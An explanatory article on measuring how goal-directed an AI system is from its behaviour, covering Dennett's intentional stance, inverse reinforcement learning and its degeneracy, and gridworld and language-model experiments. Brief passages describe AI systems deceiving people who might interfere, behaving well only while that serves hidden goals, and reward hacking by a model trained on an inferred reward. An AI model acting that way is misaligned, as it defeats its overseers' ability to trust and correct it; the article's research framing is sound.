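# Measuring how goal-directed an AI system is from its behaviour

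## What a behavioural measure of goal-directedness tries to capture

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour serves to bring about a particular outcome. A behavioural measure calculates a number for it from a record of what the system observed and did. The system may be a chess program, a robot in a maze, or a language model working on a user's task. People often judge informally how goal-directed animals and other people are, and a measure is meant to replace that judgement with a calculation that anyone can check. Two of the main proposals start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's question of when it is useful to describe a thing as having a goal.

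### A stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) borrows three examples from Dennett's *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007). One is a thrown stone, which follows a parabola. Newton's laws give this path directly, and adding a goal explains nothing more. An observer could describe the stone as wanting to reach the ground, but would still have to explain the parabola, because a thing with that goal might equally drop straight down.

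A thermostat is a borderline case. One can describe it with a rule ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or with a goal ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). The two descriptions are about equally simple, and in ordinary use they give the same predictions.

Orseau and colleagues use part of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, as their example of a game-playing computer. Its policy network takes a board position and outputs a move, and it plays at a high level even without searching through future positions. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas its goal can be described in one short phrase, "it wants to win at Go". Since the network only reacts to the current position, the example also shows that a goal can be a very useful description of a system that does no explicit planning.

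Chess is the easiest example of how knowing a system's goal helps predict its behaviour. A typical position allows a great many legal moves, but Dennett (1981) observed in *True Believers* that perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. Someone who knows that a chess computer is trying to win can therefore rule out most moves without knowing anything about its code. Often more than one plausible move remains, but choosing among those is still far more accurate than guessing among all the legal ones.

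### The intentional stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance works from the thing's physical state and the laws of nature. Someone taking the design stance assumes that it will work as its makers intended. For example, most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants in light of those beliefs. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without needing a theory of mouse brains.

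The predictor starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational, then lowers that estimate as it sees the agent make mistakes. A measure built on the stance needs a similar step, because without one it could be used to identify only flawless agents as goal-directed.

The intentional stance often gives predictions about people, animals and chess computers that we could not practically get in any other way. Dennett used the lectern in his lecture room to address the worry that the stance applies to everything. If the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, it should stay put, and it does. Dennett answered that the stance adds no predictive power in this case, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

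That answer appears to make goals relative to the predictor. Dennett accepted part of this in 1971, when he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. By 1981 he was stressing that although one is free to adopt the stance or not, whether it succeeds is an objective fact. He adapted a test case from an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians can predict every particle on Earth and so don't need to credit humans with beliefs. Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real. A broker could order 500 shares of General Motors through countless different finger movements and sounds, all with the same effect on the market, and the Martians would not see what these have in common.

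The reply seems to establish that the pattern exists, but it leaves open how much a given observer gains by using it. A Martian who already predicts every particle, for example, gains no accuracy. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues from similar considerations that a goal-directedness score measures how well a formal model fits a system, and cannot be taken to reveal an objective property of the system itself. One can accept much of this and still want the score, provided it is reported with the model used and the alternatives it was compared against.

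### From a useful description to a number

To score how useful a goal is for predicting a system's behaviour, an observer uses the goal to assign a probability to each action the system might take, then compares those probabilities with what the system did. The observer then checks how well another explanation would have predicted the same actions. Orseau and colleagues use this comparison to compute the probability that a system is an agent rather than a mere mechanism, while MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compute how much a goal improves prediction over chance. Both calculations, like most in this field, need a few standard definitions.

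A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose an action given what it has observed. The rule may be random, in which case it assigns a probability to each action.

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a model of step-by-step choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple MDP in which a language model moves through a square grid. The states are the cells, the actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves the language model where it was.

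A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that better fit the goal. When it assigns a number at each step, as is usual in an MDP, researchers call it a *reward function*. For a robot that seeks a charging station, the reward might be 1 on reaching the station and 0 otherwise.

*Log-loss* measures how badly a prediction did. If the observer gave probability *p* to the action that then occurred, the loss is −ln *p*, measured in nats. The loss is zero if the observer was certain of that action (*p* = 1), and it grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

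*Entropy* measures how random a policy is. If a policy takes action *a* with probability π(*a*), its entropy is −Σ π(*a*) ln π(*a*). This is the lowest average log-loss an observer can achieve if they know these probabilities but cannot foresee the policy's random choices.

Suppose the robot stands in an open grid with the charging station directly above it. An observer with no idea what the robot will do gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4, and has a log loss of ln 4, about 1.39 nats, whichever move the robot makes. A second observer supposes that the robot is seeking the charger but sometimes errs, and gives "up" a probability of 0.85 and each other move 0.05. This observer's loss is 0.16 nats when the robot goes up and 3.00 nats when it does anything else. If the robot does move with these probabilities, the second observer's average loss is 0.59 nats, which equals the entropy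 of the robot's policy and is 0.80 nats per move lower than the first observer's. If the robot moves at random, the second observer's average loss is 2.29 nats, which is higher than the first observer's.

With four options, an explanation can improve on chance by at most 1.39 nats per move, and it reaches that maximum only if it predicts every move with certainty.

### Capability, autonomy and the worth of the goal

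A system that repeatedly misses a target may lack the ability to reach it, or may not have that goal at all, so Arghal and colleagues call capability a confounder for behavioural measures. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) separates ability from goal-directedness by defining the latter as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". In its experiments, most models estimated the height of a block fairly well from noisy measurements when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one part of a larger task, even though they had the ability in both cases. On this definition, a weak system that does its best is fully goal-directed, and a strong system that doesn't fully use its abilities is less so, even if it gets the better result. Other measures don't separate out ability,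 so "goal-directedness" refers to somewhat different quantities depending on the measure.

Autonomy is also distinct from goal-directedness. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They grade it in six steps, from a system that can act only as its principal dictates to one that needs no oversight for any task, and grade the complexity of a system's goals on a separate scale. A chess program that waits for its user to press a key before every move has little autonomy, but all its moves serve the same goal. *Active Inference* (2026) cites an early and influential definition of software agents by Wooldridge and Jennings, which lists independence of execution and goal-directedness as separate properties.

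A high score doesn't mean that the goal is a good one, either. A program that skilfully plays chess to lose is about as predictable as one that plays to win. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the same top score to a policy that is uniquely best at achieving a goal and to one that is uniquely best at defeating it. They mention that a minus sign could mark the second case, but leave it out for simplicity.

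### Why AI safety researchers want a score

In many accounts of how AI could do serious harm, a system steadily pursues a goal its makers did not intend. These accounts usually rely on *convergent instrumental subgoals*, which are intermediate aims that would help with almost any final goal. Gaining resources is one example, and deceiving people who might interfere may be another. A system that only loosely pursues its goal has little reason to go to such lengths. Everitt and colleagues call excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for an AI to use unsafe or unethical means towards a longer-term end. They add that many ethical principles depend on goal-directedness being partial; for example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud.

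If that is right, developers have a reason to monitor goal-directedness while they train a model. They also have a reason to increase it, since a more goal-directed model is probably a more useful autonomous agent.

A commenter on *grokking the intentional stance*, a post on the AI forum LessWrong, objects that Dennett's idea cannot support the case for risk alone. The stance can show at most that a system's behaviour has been predictable in the circumstances people have observed, none of which involved human extinction. Arguing that the system would keep pursuing its goal where doing so was catastrophic requires something more, such as knowledge of its internal mechanism, a trend across systems, or an account of what kinds of solution training tends to produce. This objection seems correct, and it means that a behavioural score can only provide evidence for one premise of a longer argument.

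Researchers can also probe a model's internals for signs of a goal, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal workings. Behaviour lets an observer compare such systems on the same terms. Internal evidence is still valuable as a check, because a system with unintended goals may behave well for as long as good behaviour serves those goals. Arghal and colleagues give this as one reason to combine the two methods.

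### Four questions for any measure

Before computing a score, evaluators have to choose a goal to test, another explanation to compare it with, the features of the world the goal concerns, and the situations in which to observe the system.

Choosing which goal to test for is hard because different goals can produce the same behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse running towards a piece of cheese. The mouse may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and in a maze with a single piece of cheese, all of these goals predict the same steps. Sometimes the user has stated the goal in an instruction, but in other cases the observer only suspects one. For example, MacDermott and colleagues describe a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction. The observer then has to search through a set of candidate goals,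 known as a *hypothesis class*. The larger the set, the more likely it is that one of the goals will fit the behaviour by accident.

Random choice is the easiest competing explanation to beat. Suppose an observer credits Dennett's lectern with five options, moving in one of four directions or staying put. Random choice then gives a log loss of ln 5, about 1.61 nats, per step. The goal of remaining at the centre of the world removes all of that loss, but it predicts no better than the explanation that lecterns do not move. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, an essay by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, suggests the demanding standard that a goal should unite facts a mechanical account would leave unconnected. An animal's goal of getting food meets this standard because the animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation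 covers just those behaviours. A simple thermostat would fail, since one switching mechanism accounts for everything it does.

The observer defines a goal over certain features of the world, called *target variables*, such as the robot's position or the state of its battery. If the observer leaves out a variable that the system's goal depends on, a strongly goal-directed system can look aimless. Almost any consistent behaviour can pass as the pursuit of a goal if the observer counts the system's own actions as outcomes, because the goal can then be to act in exactly that way. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that scoring a language model on goals about the text it produces would tell us little.

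The situations matter because two explanations can predict the same behaviour in one setting and different behaviour in another. A robot with a jammed steering mechanism that goes up 85% of the time, wherever the charger is, would have scored the same 0.80 nats in the example above as one that seeks the charger. To tell them apart, the observer has to move the charger, say to the robot's left. If the robot now goes left, the log loss on that move is 0.16 nats for the charger hypothesis and 3.00 nats for the jammed-steering hypothesis.

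## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and why some goal fits any behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the usual method for inferring what goal a system might be pursuing from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and an algorithm searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. In IRL, the observer starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would account for it. Finding a reward function that accounts well for a system's actions doesn't show that the system is goal-directed, because for any behaviour, there is some reward function that accounts for it perfectly.

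### Many rewards fit the same actions

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that an observed policy was optimal and asked which reward functions would make it so. A policy is optimal if, in every state, the action it picks leads to at least as much expected future reward as any other action. A reward *t* steps away is usually multiplied by γ^*t*, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. If the observer knows the transition probabilities, the conditions for optimality are linear inequalities in the rewards, which a computer can solve easily.

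A robot is in a corridor of three cells, with a charger in the right-hand cell. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it moves into an end wall. The robot always moves right. Let *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ be the rewards for a step that ends in the left, middle and right cell, and let the discount factor γ be 0.9. Always moving right is then optimal exactly when *r*₃ ≥ *r*₂ and *r*₁ ≤ 0.1*r*₂ + 0.9*r*₃.

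The rewards (0, 0, 1), which describe a robot that wants the charger, meet both conditions. So do (−5, 0, 0), which describe a robot that dislikes the left-hand cell and is indifferent to the charger, and (0.8, 0, 1), which describe a robot that likes the left-hand cell nearly as much as the charger. The rewards (0, 0, 0) also meet both conditions, because when every reward is zero, no action is worse than any other and every policy is optimal, in this corridor or any other environment.

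Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and suggested choosing, from the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This rules out the zero reward, but the criterion comes from the observer, not from the robot's behaviour.

### Allowing for mistakes

If the observer assumes the robot is optimal, a single move to the left would rule out the charger as its goal. *Maximum entropy IRL*, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, drops that assumption. The observer picks some features of outcomes, such as time spent charging, and records their average totals in the observed behaviour. Many policies would produce the same totals, and the method selects the most random of them because it adds as few assumptions as possible beyond the totals.

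For a single decision, MacDermott and colleagues give the resulting probability of action *d* in situation *s* as

π(*d* | *s*) = exp(E[Σ *w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ | *d*, *s*]) / Σ_*d′* exp(E[Σ *w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ | *d′*, *s*])

Here the *f*ᵢ are the features, the *w*ᵢ are weights that the method fits to the data, and the weighted sum is the inferred utility. This is a *softmax* rule, which makes better actions more likely but gives every action some chance of being chosen. Researchers often multiply the utility by a *rationality parameter* β, which is 0 for an agent that chooses at random and approaches infinity for one that always chooses the best action.

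With β fixed, the rule's log-loss depends on the scale of the utilities, even though rescaling them doesn't change the goal. Suppose a mouse chooses between two directions, with utility 1 for finding the cheese and −1 for missing it. With β = 1, the rule gives the direction of the cheese a probability of 0.88, so the log-loss is 0.13 nats for a mouse that always finds the cheese. If the observer writes the same goal as 2 and −2, the loss falls to 0.018. For a mouse that finds the cheese only 80% of the time, the same change raises the average loss from 0.53 to 0.82, which is worse than chance (0.69). MacDermott and colleagues' own measure avoids this problem by fitting β separately for each goal.

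Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* deals with degeneracy by keeping a probability distribution over reward functions instead of choosing one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reward after seeing some actions is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of those actions under that reward.

In the earlier example, where the charger was directly above the robot, the charger hypothesis gave "up" a probability of 0.85 and random choice gave it 0.25. If the observer starts with 10% on the charger and 90% on random choice, three moves up raise the probability of the charger hypothesis to about 81%. A third hypothesis, that the robot likes being near the top wall, also gives "up" a probability of 0.85, so the odds between the charger and the wall stay at their prior value as long as the charger is above the robot.

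### Why a perfect fit is too easy

An observer could measure how goal-directed a system is by searching through all reward functions, keeping the one that best predicts the system's actions, and scoring the system by how good those predictions are.

Let π be any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. If the reward is 1 for the action π takes and 0 for any other, an agent that maximises this reward does exactly what π does. With four possible actions and β = 5, the softmax rule gives each observed action a probability of 0.98, and the log-loss goes to zero as β grows.

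Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of a robot that only twitches. The robot perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which it twitches at each step and 0 to every other history, but nobody would call it goal-directed.

Random policies are no harder to fit. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that trade reward against entropy, for which the softmax rule is the best policy. For any function *V* that assigns a number to each state, the reward

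*r*(*s*, *a*) = (1/β) ln π(*a* | *s*) + *V*(*s*) − γ E[*V*(*s′*)]

reproduces π exactly, where *s′* is the next state. There is one such reward for every choice of *V*, so there are infinitely many. (If *V* is zero everywhere, the reward for an action is just the logarithm of how often the system takes it, divided by β.)

It follows that, for any policy, the lowest log-loss over all reward functions equals the policy's entropy. This measure therefore captures only how predictable a system is, not how goal-directed it is. For example, a robot with jammed steering scores as well as one that navigates perfectly to its charger.

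### Goals about outcomes, and simple goals

One objection is that these rewards shouldn't count because they are about the system's own actions. The goals people usually ascribe to each other are about outcomes, and outcome-based goals don't fit every behaviour.

For example, suppose the corridor robot can also stay put, and it shuttles endlessly between the left and middle cells. No reward that depends only on the robot's position can make this strictly better than the alternatives. Moving from left to middle beats staying only if the middle cell is better, and moving back beats staying only if the left cell is better. Both can't be true, so such a reward can at most make the two cells equally good. Standing still is then as good as shuttling, so the goal predicts shuttling no better than it predicts standing still.

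This protection depends on what the observer counts as the state. If the state includes the robot's previous cell, the reward can be 1 for each step between the left and middle cells, in either direction, and 0 for anything else. Shuttling is then strictly better than every alternative. A utility function over whole histories, as in Shah's example, can depend on any such information about the past.

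Another reply is that the made-up rewards are complicated. In an open grid of 100 cells with four moves, a reward that lists the robot's action in each cell takes 200 bits to write down, while naming the charger's cell takes about 7 bits. An observer who prefers short descriptions would choose the charger as the robot's goal.

I think this reply is right about policies with no pattern, but it does little to exclude the twitching robot, since "always twitch" is about as short as a goal can be. To exclude the robot, the observer must also check whether the goal is shorter than a direct description of the behaviour.

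### Rational, anti-rational and indifferent planners

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that a preference for simplicity has a deeper problem when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. They want to learn what humans want, and humans make systematic mistakes, so they split an agent into a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, the rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The observer tries to recover both from the policy. They assume the observer knows the policy perfectly, to show that the problem isn't a shortage of data.

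Every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. For example, a planner might output the same policy whatever the reward. The observer therefore needs some reason to prefer one pair of planner and reward function to another. The natural candidate is Occam's razor, which favours the pair that the shortest computer program can specify.

No pair of planner and reward can be much shorter than the policy, because running the planner on the reward outputs the policy. But several absurd pairs come very close to this minimum. One combines a planner that ignores its reward with a reward of zero. Another combines a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does. A third combines a planner that greedily minimises its reward with a reward of −1 for whatever the policy does.

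Sensible pairs of planner and reward can also be reversed. If a planner *p* with reward *R* produces the policy, so does the opposite planner with reward −*R*, and the two extra minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length. For example, a person who wins at chess may be a good player who wants to win, or a player who wants to lose but always picks the move that most damages that aim.

The last premise is that the pair we would consider reasonable is longer than the absurd ones. It has to specify human biases in detail, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also depends on judgements about what is rational, which vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this premise informally and state it as a conjecture. If it is true, Occam's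 razor favours the wrong answers. They conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about the reward or the planner, which observation alone cannot supply.

One reply is that program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the reasonable pair would be the shortest in some languages. They restrict their results to languages that can express operations such as negation briefly. But designing a language to favour the right pair would require already knowing that pair.

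People also seem able to infer what others want from their behaviour, since they often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people share normative assumptions. They think there are many options between assuming that an agent is noisily rational and assuming nothing except simplicity. For example, an observer could start with a noisily rational planner and adjust it to account for the agent's systematic errors.

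The conjecture is less convincing for some AI systems than for humans. A chess program may consist of a short search algorithm and a short objective, which would make the reasonable pair about as simple as the absurd ones. Occam's razor would then no longer favour the absurd pairs, but it would still not be enough to identify the reasonable one.

A measure of goal-directedness does not need to distinguish maximising a reward from minimising its negative, because both descriptions treat the behaviour as organised around the same outcome. The planner that ignores its reward is a bigger problem, since it accounts for the same behaviour with no goal at all. However, the shortest program for playing Go well may itself search for winning moves, so this supposedly goal-free description would contain the goal. Program length alone does not reveal this, which is a reason to limit the mechanical descriptions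 that an observer may use, or to count their computing time.

### Wrong assumptions about the agent

In practice, observers assume a planner, usually the softmax rule, which may be the wrong one. Arghal and colleagues cite Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2023) for two weaknesses of IRL: the observer's model of how the agent behaves may be wrong, and the data may fit more than one reward.

The corridor shows how the first of these leads to a wrong goal. Suppose a robot values the left-hand cell at 0.6, the middle at 0 and the charger at 1, but is short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.5. Staying at the left is worth 1.2 to it and going to the charger is worth 1, so it stays. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will wrongly conclude that the robot values the left-hand cell at 0.9 or more, and will only become more confident by watching for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann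 make a similar point about the softmax rule, which treats mistakes as random and so leads to wrong conclusions when an agent repeats the same one.

### What experiments can identify

An observer who can change the environment learns much more about the agent's reward. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh (2016) distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. One is harmless, because adding a constant to a reward function or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best. The other arises because the observer has seen the agent in too few environments, and it disappears if the observer can watch an optimal agent under every possible set of transition probabilities.

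For instance, the observer could offer the corridor robot two gates. One leads permanently to the left-hand cell. The other leads permanently to the charger with probability *q*, and otherwise to the middle cell. A robot with rewards (0.8, 0, 1) prefers the second gate only when *q* is above 0.8, whereas one with rewards (0, 0, 1) prefers it whenever *q* is above zero. From enough choices like this, the observer can work out how much the robot values each cell relative to the others.

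Arghal and colleagues note that such experiments require an agent that sees the whole state, maximises utility and generalises perfectly to new environments, and an observer who can design those environments. They consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built from language models. Experiments also don't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a planner that minimises the opposite reward would choose the same gate every time.

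### Rewards recovered from language models

Researchers have mostly applied IRL to language models trained by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which a reward model scores responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. These language models are good test cases because researchers know the reward model and can compare it with the reward that IRL recovers.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. They then fitted a reward that scores non-toxic text above toxic text. The recovered rewards classified 84% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

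As a further check, they retrained the original models with the recovered rewards. The smaller model's probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. The larger model's fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2% under the original reward. They also found degeneracy in practice, since eight rewards for the smaller model classified text about equally well even though some mainly penalised toxicity and others mainly rewarded its absence.

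Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, applied Bayesian IRL to models as large as Llama-3.1-8B. They split their data into five rounds and used the distribution over rewards from each round as the prior for the next. On Llama-3.2-1B, the distribution narrowed steadily, and training on rewards from the second round onwards reduced toxicity about as well as training on the true reward. Training on the first-round reward led to *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing what its designers wanted. The model avoided toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off abruptly. A reward can therefore fit the observed behaviour reasonably well and still be a poor guide to what happens when a model optimises it. The narrowing is also limited as evidence because the method considered only rewards that are linear in fixed features of the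 text, and a reward outside that set might fit better.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compared models before and after RLHF. They trained a network to pick out the post-RLHF model's response from a set of responses otherwise written by the earlier model, and used the network's score as the recovered reward. Across five known reward models, the rank correlation between recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They then trained new models on the recovered rewards. When GPT-4 compared these with the originals, it preferred the new models' responses 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

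In theory, the reward that this method recovers is the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability of giving a response and the earlier model's, plus a term that is the same for all responses to a prompt. Such a reward exists for almost any two models, even if the second is broken, so it closely resembles the reward for doing whatever the policy does. The important evidence is therefore the agreement with known reward models, which an observer would not have for a goal that nobody intended. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on the same comparisons without a separate reward model, reproduced the behaviour slightly better, so an explicit reward was not necessary.

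Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small grid, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They fitted a value to each state and predicted that the model would tend to move to the neighbouring state with the highest value. For states outside the fitting data, this correctly predicted 29% of the actions the model chose without reasoning and 45% of those it chose after reasoning, compared with 25% for uniform guessing. The method describes each state by the model's internal activations, so it isn't purely behavioural.

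The low figures don't show that the model lacked a goal. When Okcu and colleagues sampled the model's preferred move at many points during its reasoning, 77% of these moves lay on a shortest route. In a separate experiment with four rooms, replacing the model's actions with optimal ones raised the accuracy of the same fitting method from 45% to 96%. The activations evidently contained enough information to order the states well, but the model's own actions did not follow any ordering that the method could find. Either the model acted inconsistently, or it did not choose by a rule that looks one step ahead.

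### Making a fit informative

Finding a reward that fits a system's behaviour is evidence of a goal only if the fit could have failed. The observer can make failure possible by restricting the variables that the reward may depend on. For example, a reward that depends only on position can't explain the shuttling robot, but one that also depends on the previous cell can. However, a restriction may exclude the system's real goal.

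Penalising complicated goals removes rewards that merely list the system's actions. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that if the observer may use any program, a direct description of a policy is never much longer than a goal and planner that produce it. A penalty can therefore favour a goal over a direct description only if the observer also restricts the programs or takes running time into account.

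The observer can also require that the goal predict behaviour better than a specific alternative explanation, such as a fixed habit or a simple reaction to the last thing the system observed. The goal "always twitch" fails this test because it predicts no better than a habit of twitching. Dennett's example of a lectern that wants to stay put fails for the same reason.

Finally, the observer can infer a reward from behaviour in one environment and test whether it predicts behaviour in another. For example, moving the charger distinguishes a robot that seeks it from one with jammed steering.

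## Comparing a goal explanation with a mechanical one

Orseau and colleagues call a system a *device* when they describe it directly by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* when they describe it by a goal and derive its actions from that goal. Their score is the probability that the system is an agent given its behaviour, assuming the two descriptions were equally likely beforehand.

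### Averaging over devices and agents

The observer doesn't know which rule a device follows or which goal an agent has, and so has to average over many candidates. For devices, the observer lists possible rules *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on. Each rule gives a probability to the outputs *y* that the system produced, given the inputs *x* that it received. The observer also gives each rule a prior weight *w*ᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. If the system is some device or other, the probability of its outputs is

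*D*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *d*ᵢ(*y* | *x*)

Statisticians call this weighted average a *mixture*. Its log-loss is at most ln(1/*w*ᵢ) higher than that of rule *i*. If the right rule had a prior weight of 1%, for example, not knowing it adds at most 4.6 nats to the observer's log-loss, however long the record is.

For agents, the observer lists possible goals, each written as a utility function, and assumes a model of the environment. Each utility function, combined with the model, determines which actions are best at each step. The agent is *ε-greedy*, meaning it takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and one of the other actions with probability ε, choosing evenly within each group. An agent with ε = 0 always takes one of the best actions.

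Since ε is also unknown, the observer averages over all values from 0 to 1, treating them as equally likely. If the system made *T* moves and *B* of them were best for goal *j*, the result is

πⱼ(*y* | *x*) = Π *c*ₜ / [(*T* + 1) × C(*T*, *B*)]

The factor *c*ₜ accounts for the choice within a group. For instance, it is 1/2 if move *t* was one of two moves tied for best, and 1/3 if it was one of three inferior moves. C(*T*, *B*) is the number of ways to pick *B* moves out of *T*.

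Suppose a robot makes ten moves in a grid, and at each step exactly one of the four directions is best for reaching its charger. If all ten moves are best, the formula gives a probability of 1/11, which is a log-loss of 2.40 nats. If nine are best, it gives 1/330, or 5.80 nats. Random choice would give a log-loss of 10 ln 4, or 13.86 nats, so reaching the charger remains a good explanation of the robot's moves despite the mistake.

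With a prior weight *v*ⱼ for each goal, the mixture of agents is

*A*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *v*ⱼ πⱼ(*y* | *x*)

Bayes' rule then gives the score. The equal priors of 1/2 cancel, leaving

P(agent | *x*, *y*) = *A*(*y* | *x*) / [*A*(*y* | *x*) + *D*(*y* | *x*)]

In the general theory, both mixtures can range over all computer programs, with more weight on short ones. The experiments used much smaller sets.

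### The gridworld experiment

Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a small maze containing a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. The agent mixture had four equally weighted goals, each to reach a different balloon.

The devices reacted to a *context*, made up of the triangle's last move and the kind of cell ahead of it in that direction. There were four possible moves and six kinds of cell (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons), which gave 24 contexts. A device that always makes the same move in the same context can follow any of 4²⁴ rules, or about 280 trillion. The mixture also included devices that move randomly, with probabilities that depend on the context.

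This large mixture reduces to a rule for predicting the next move. In any context, the probability of a move is (n + 1)/(N + 4), where n is the number of times the triangle has already made that move in that context and N is the number of previous visits to the context. On a first visit, each move has probability 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move on each of its first six visits, that move has probability 7/10 on the seventh.

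The first behaviour was running in circles for 25 steps. If the circle involves only four contexts, the triangle visits each of them six or seven times and always makes the same move there. The loss is 4.43 nats for a context visited six times and 4.79 for one visited seven times, for a total of about 18.1, very close to the 18.01 that Orseau and colleagues report. Nearly all of this loss comes from learning the habit. Random choice would give a loss of 34.66 nats, and the agent mixture did worse still, at 37.48, because having any of the four balloons as a goal doesn't explain going in circles.

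| Behaviour | Device loss | Agent loss | Favoured explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, over 100 million to 1 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, over 10 million to 1 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |

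For the direct route, the losses differ by 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85 nats, so the triangle's moves were e^6.85, or about 940, times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. With equal priors, the posterior probability of "agent" is 940/941, or 0.999.

The slow route to the blue balloon got much higher odds than the direct route to the magenta one, even though it wasted 30 steps. This is because the posterior measures the evidence for a goal, which accumulates with every move, rather than how efficiently or consistently the system pursues that goal. On the slow route, the agent mixture beat random choice by 19.5 nats over 66 moves, or 0.29 per move, where perfect prediction would gain 1.39. A per-move figure like this is closer to a degree of goal-directedness.

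The experimenters chose all the paths themselves, so the results show that the method's output matches their intuitions in clear cases. Orseau and colleagues suggest comparing the output with human judgements, which would be a stronger test.

### Changing goals along the way

People often change their minds partway through a task, so Orseau and colleagues also tried a mixture in which the agent may switch goals with probability 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. They tested it on a path that headed towards one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one.

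On this path, the device had a loss of 64.49 and the switching agent had a loss of 30.30, so the odds favoured "agent" by about 700 trillion to 1. An agent that had to keep one goal throughout had a loss of 92.14. If the observer had considered only such agents, the odds would have favoured "device" by about a trillion to 1.

Each switch adds to the loss, so allowing switches does not make everything look like an agent. At step 20, for example, a switch adds about ln 21 + ln 4, or 4.4 nats. A correctly predicted move lowers the loss by at most 1.39 nats compared with chance, so the agent must keep its new goal for at least four moves before assuming a switch lowers the total loss.

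The method also gives a probability for each goal as the triangle moves. The goal remains uncertain while the route is a sensible way to reach more than one balloon. After the triangle turned round, for instance, the green balloon became clearly the most probable goal only once the triangle had passed the entrance to the middle corridor.

### Random movement and the need for a baseline

Orseau and colleagues also moved the triangle at random for 100 steps. The device loss was 141.64 and the agent loss 144.11. The difference of 2.47 nats gives "device" a probability of 92%.

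However, giving every move a probability of 1/4 would have resulted in a loss of 100 ln 4, or 138.6 nats. Both explanations had a higher loss, so the 92% compares two explanations that failed to predict the moves.

After moving up and meeting a wall, the triangle went right all four times. This was a coincidence, but the device mixture fitted it as a habit and had a loss of 3.56 nats on those moves, compared with 5.55 for chance. More often there was no apparent habit to learn. After moving left with an empty cell ahead, for example, the triangle went up four times, down five times, left twice and right five times. The device loss for these 16 moves was 24.1 nats, compared with 22.2 for chance.

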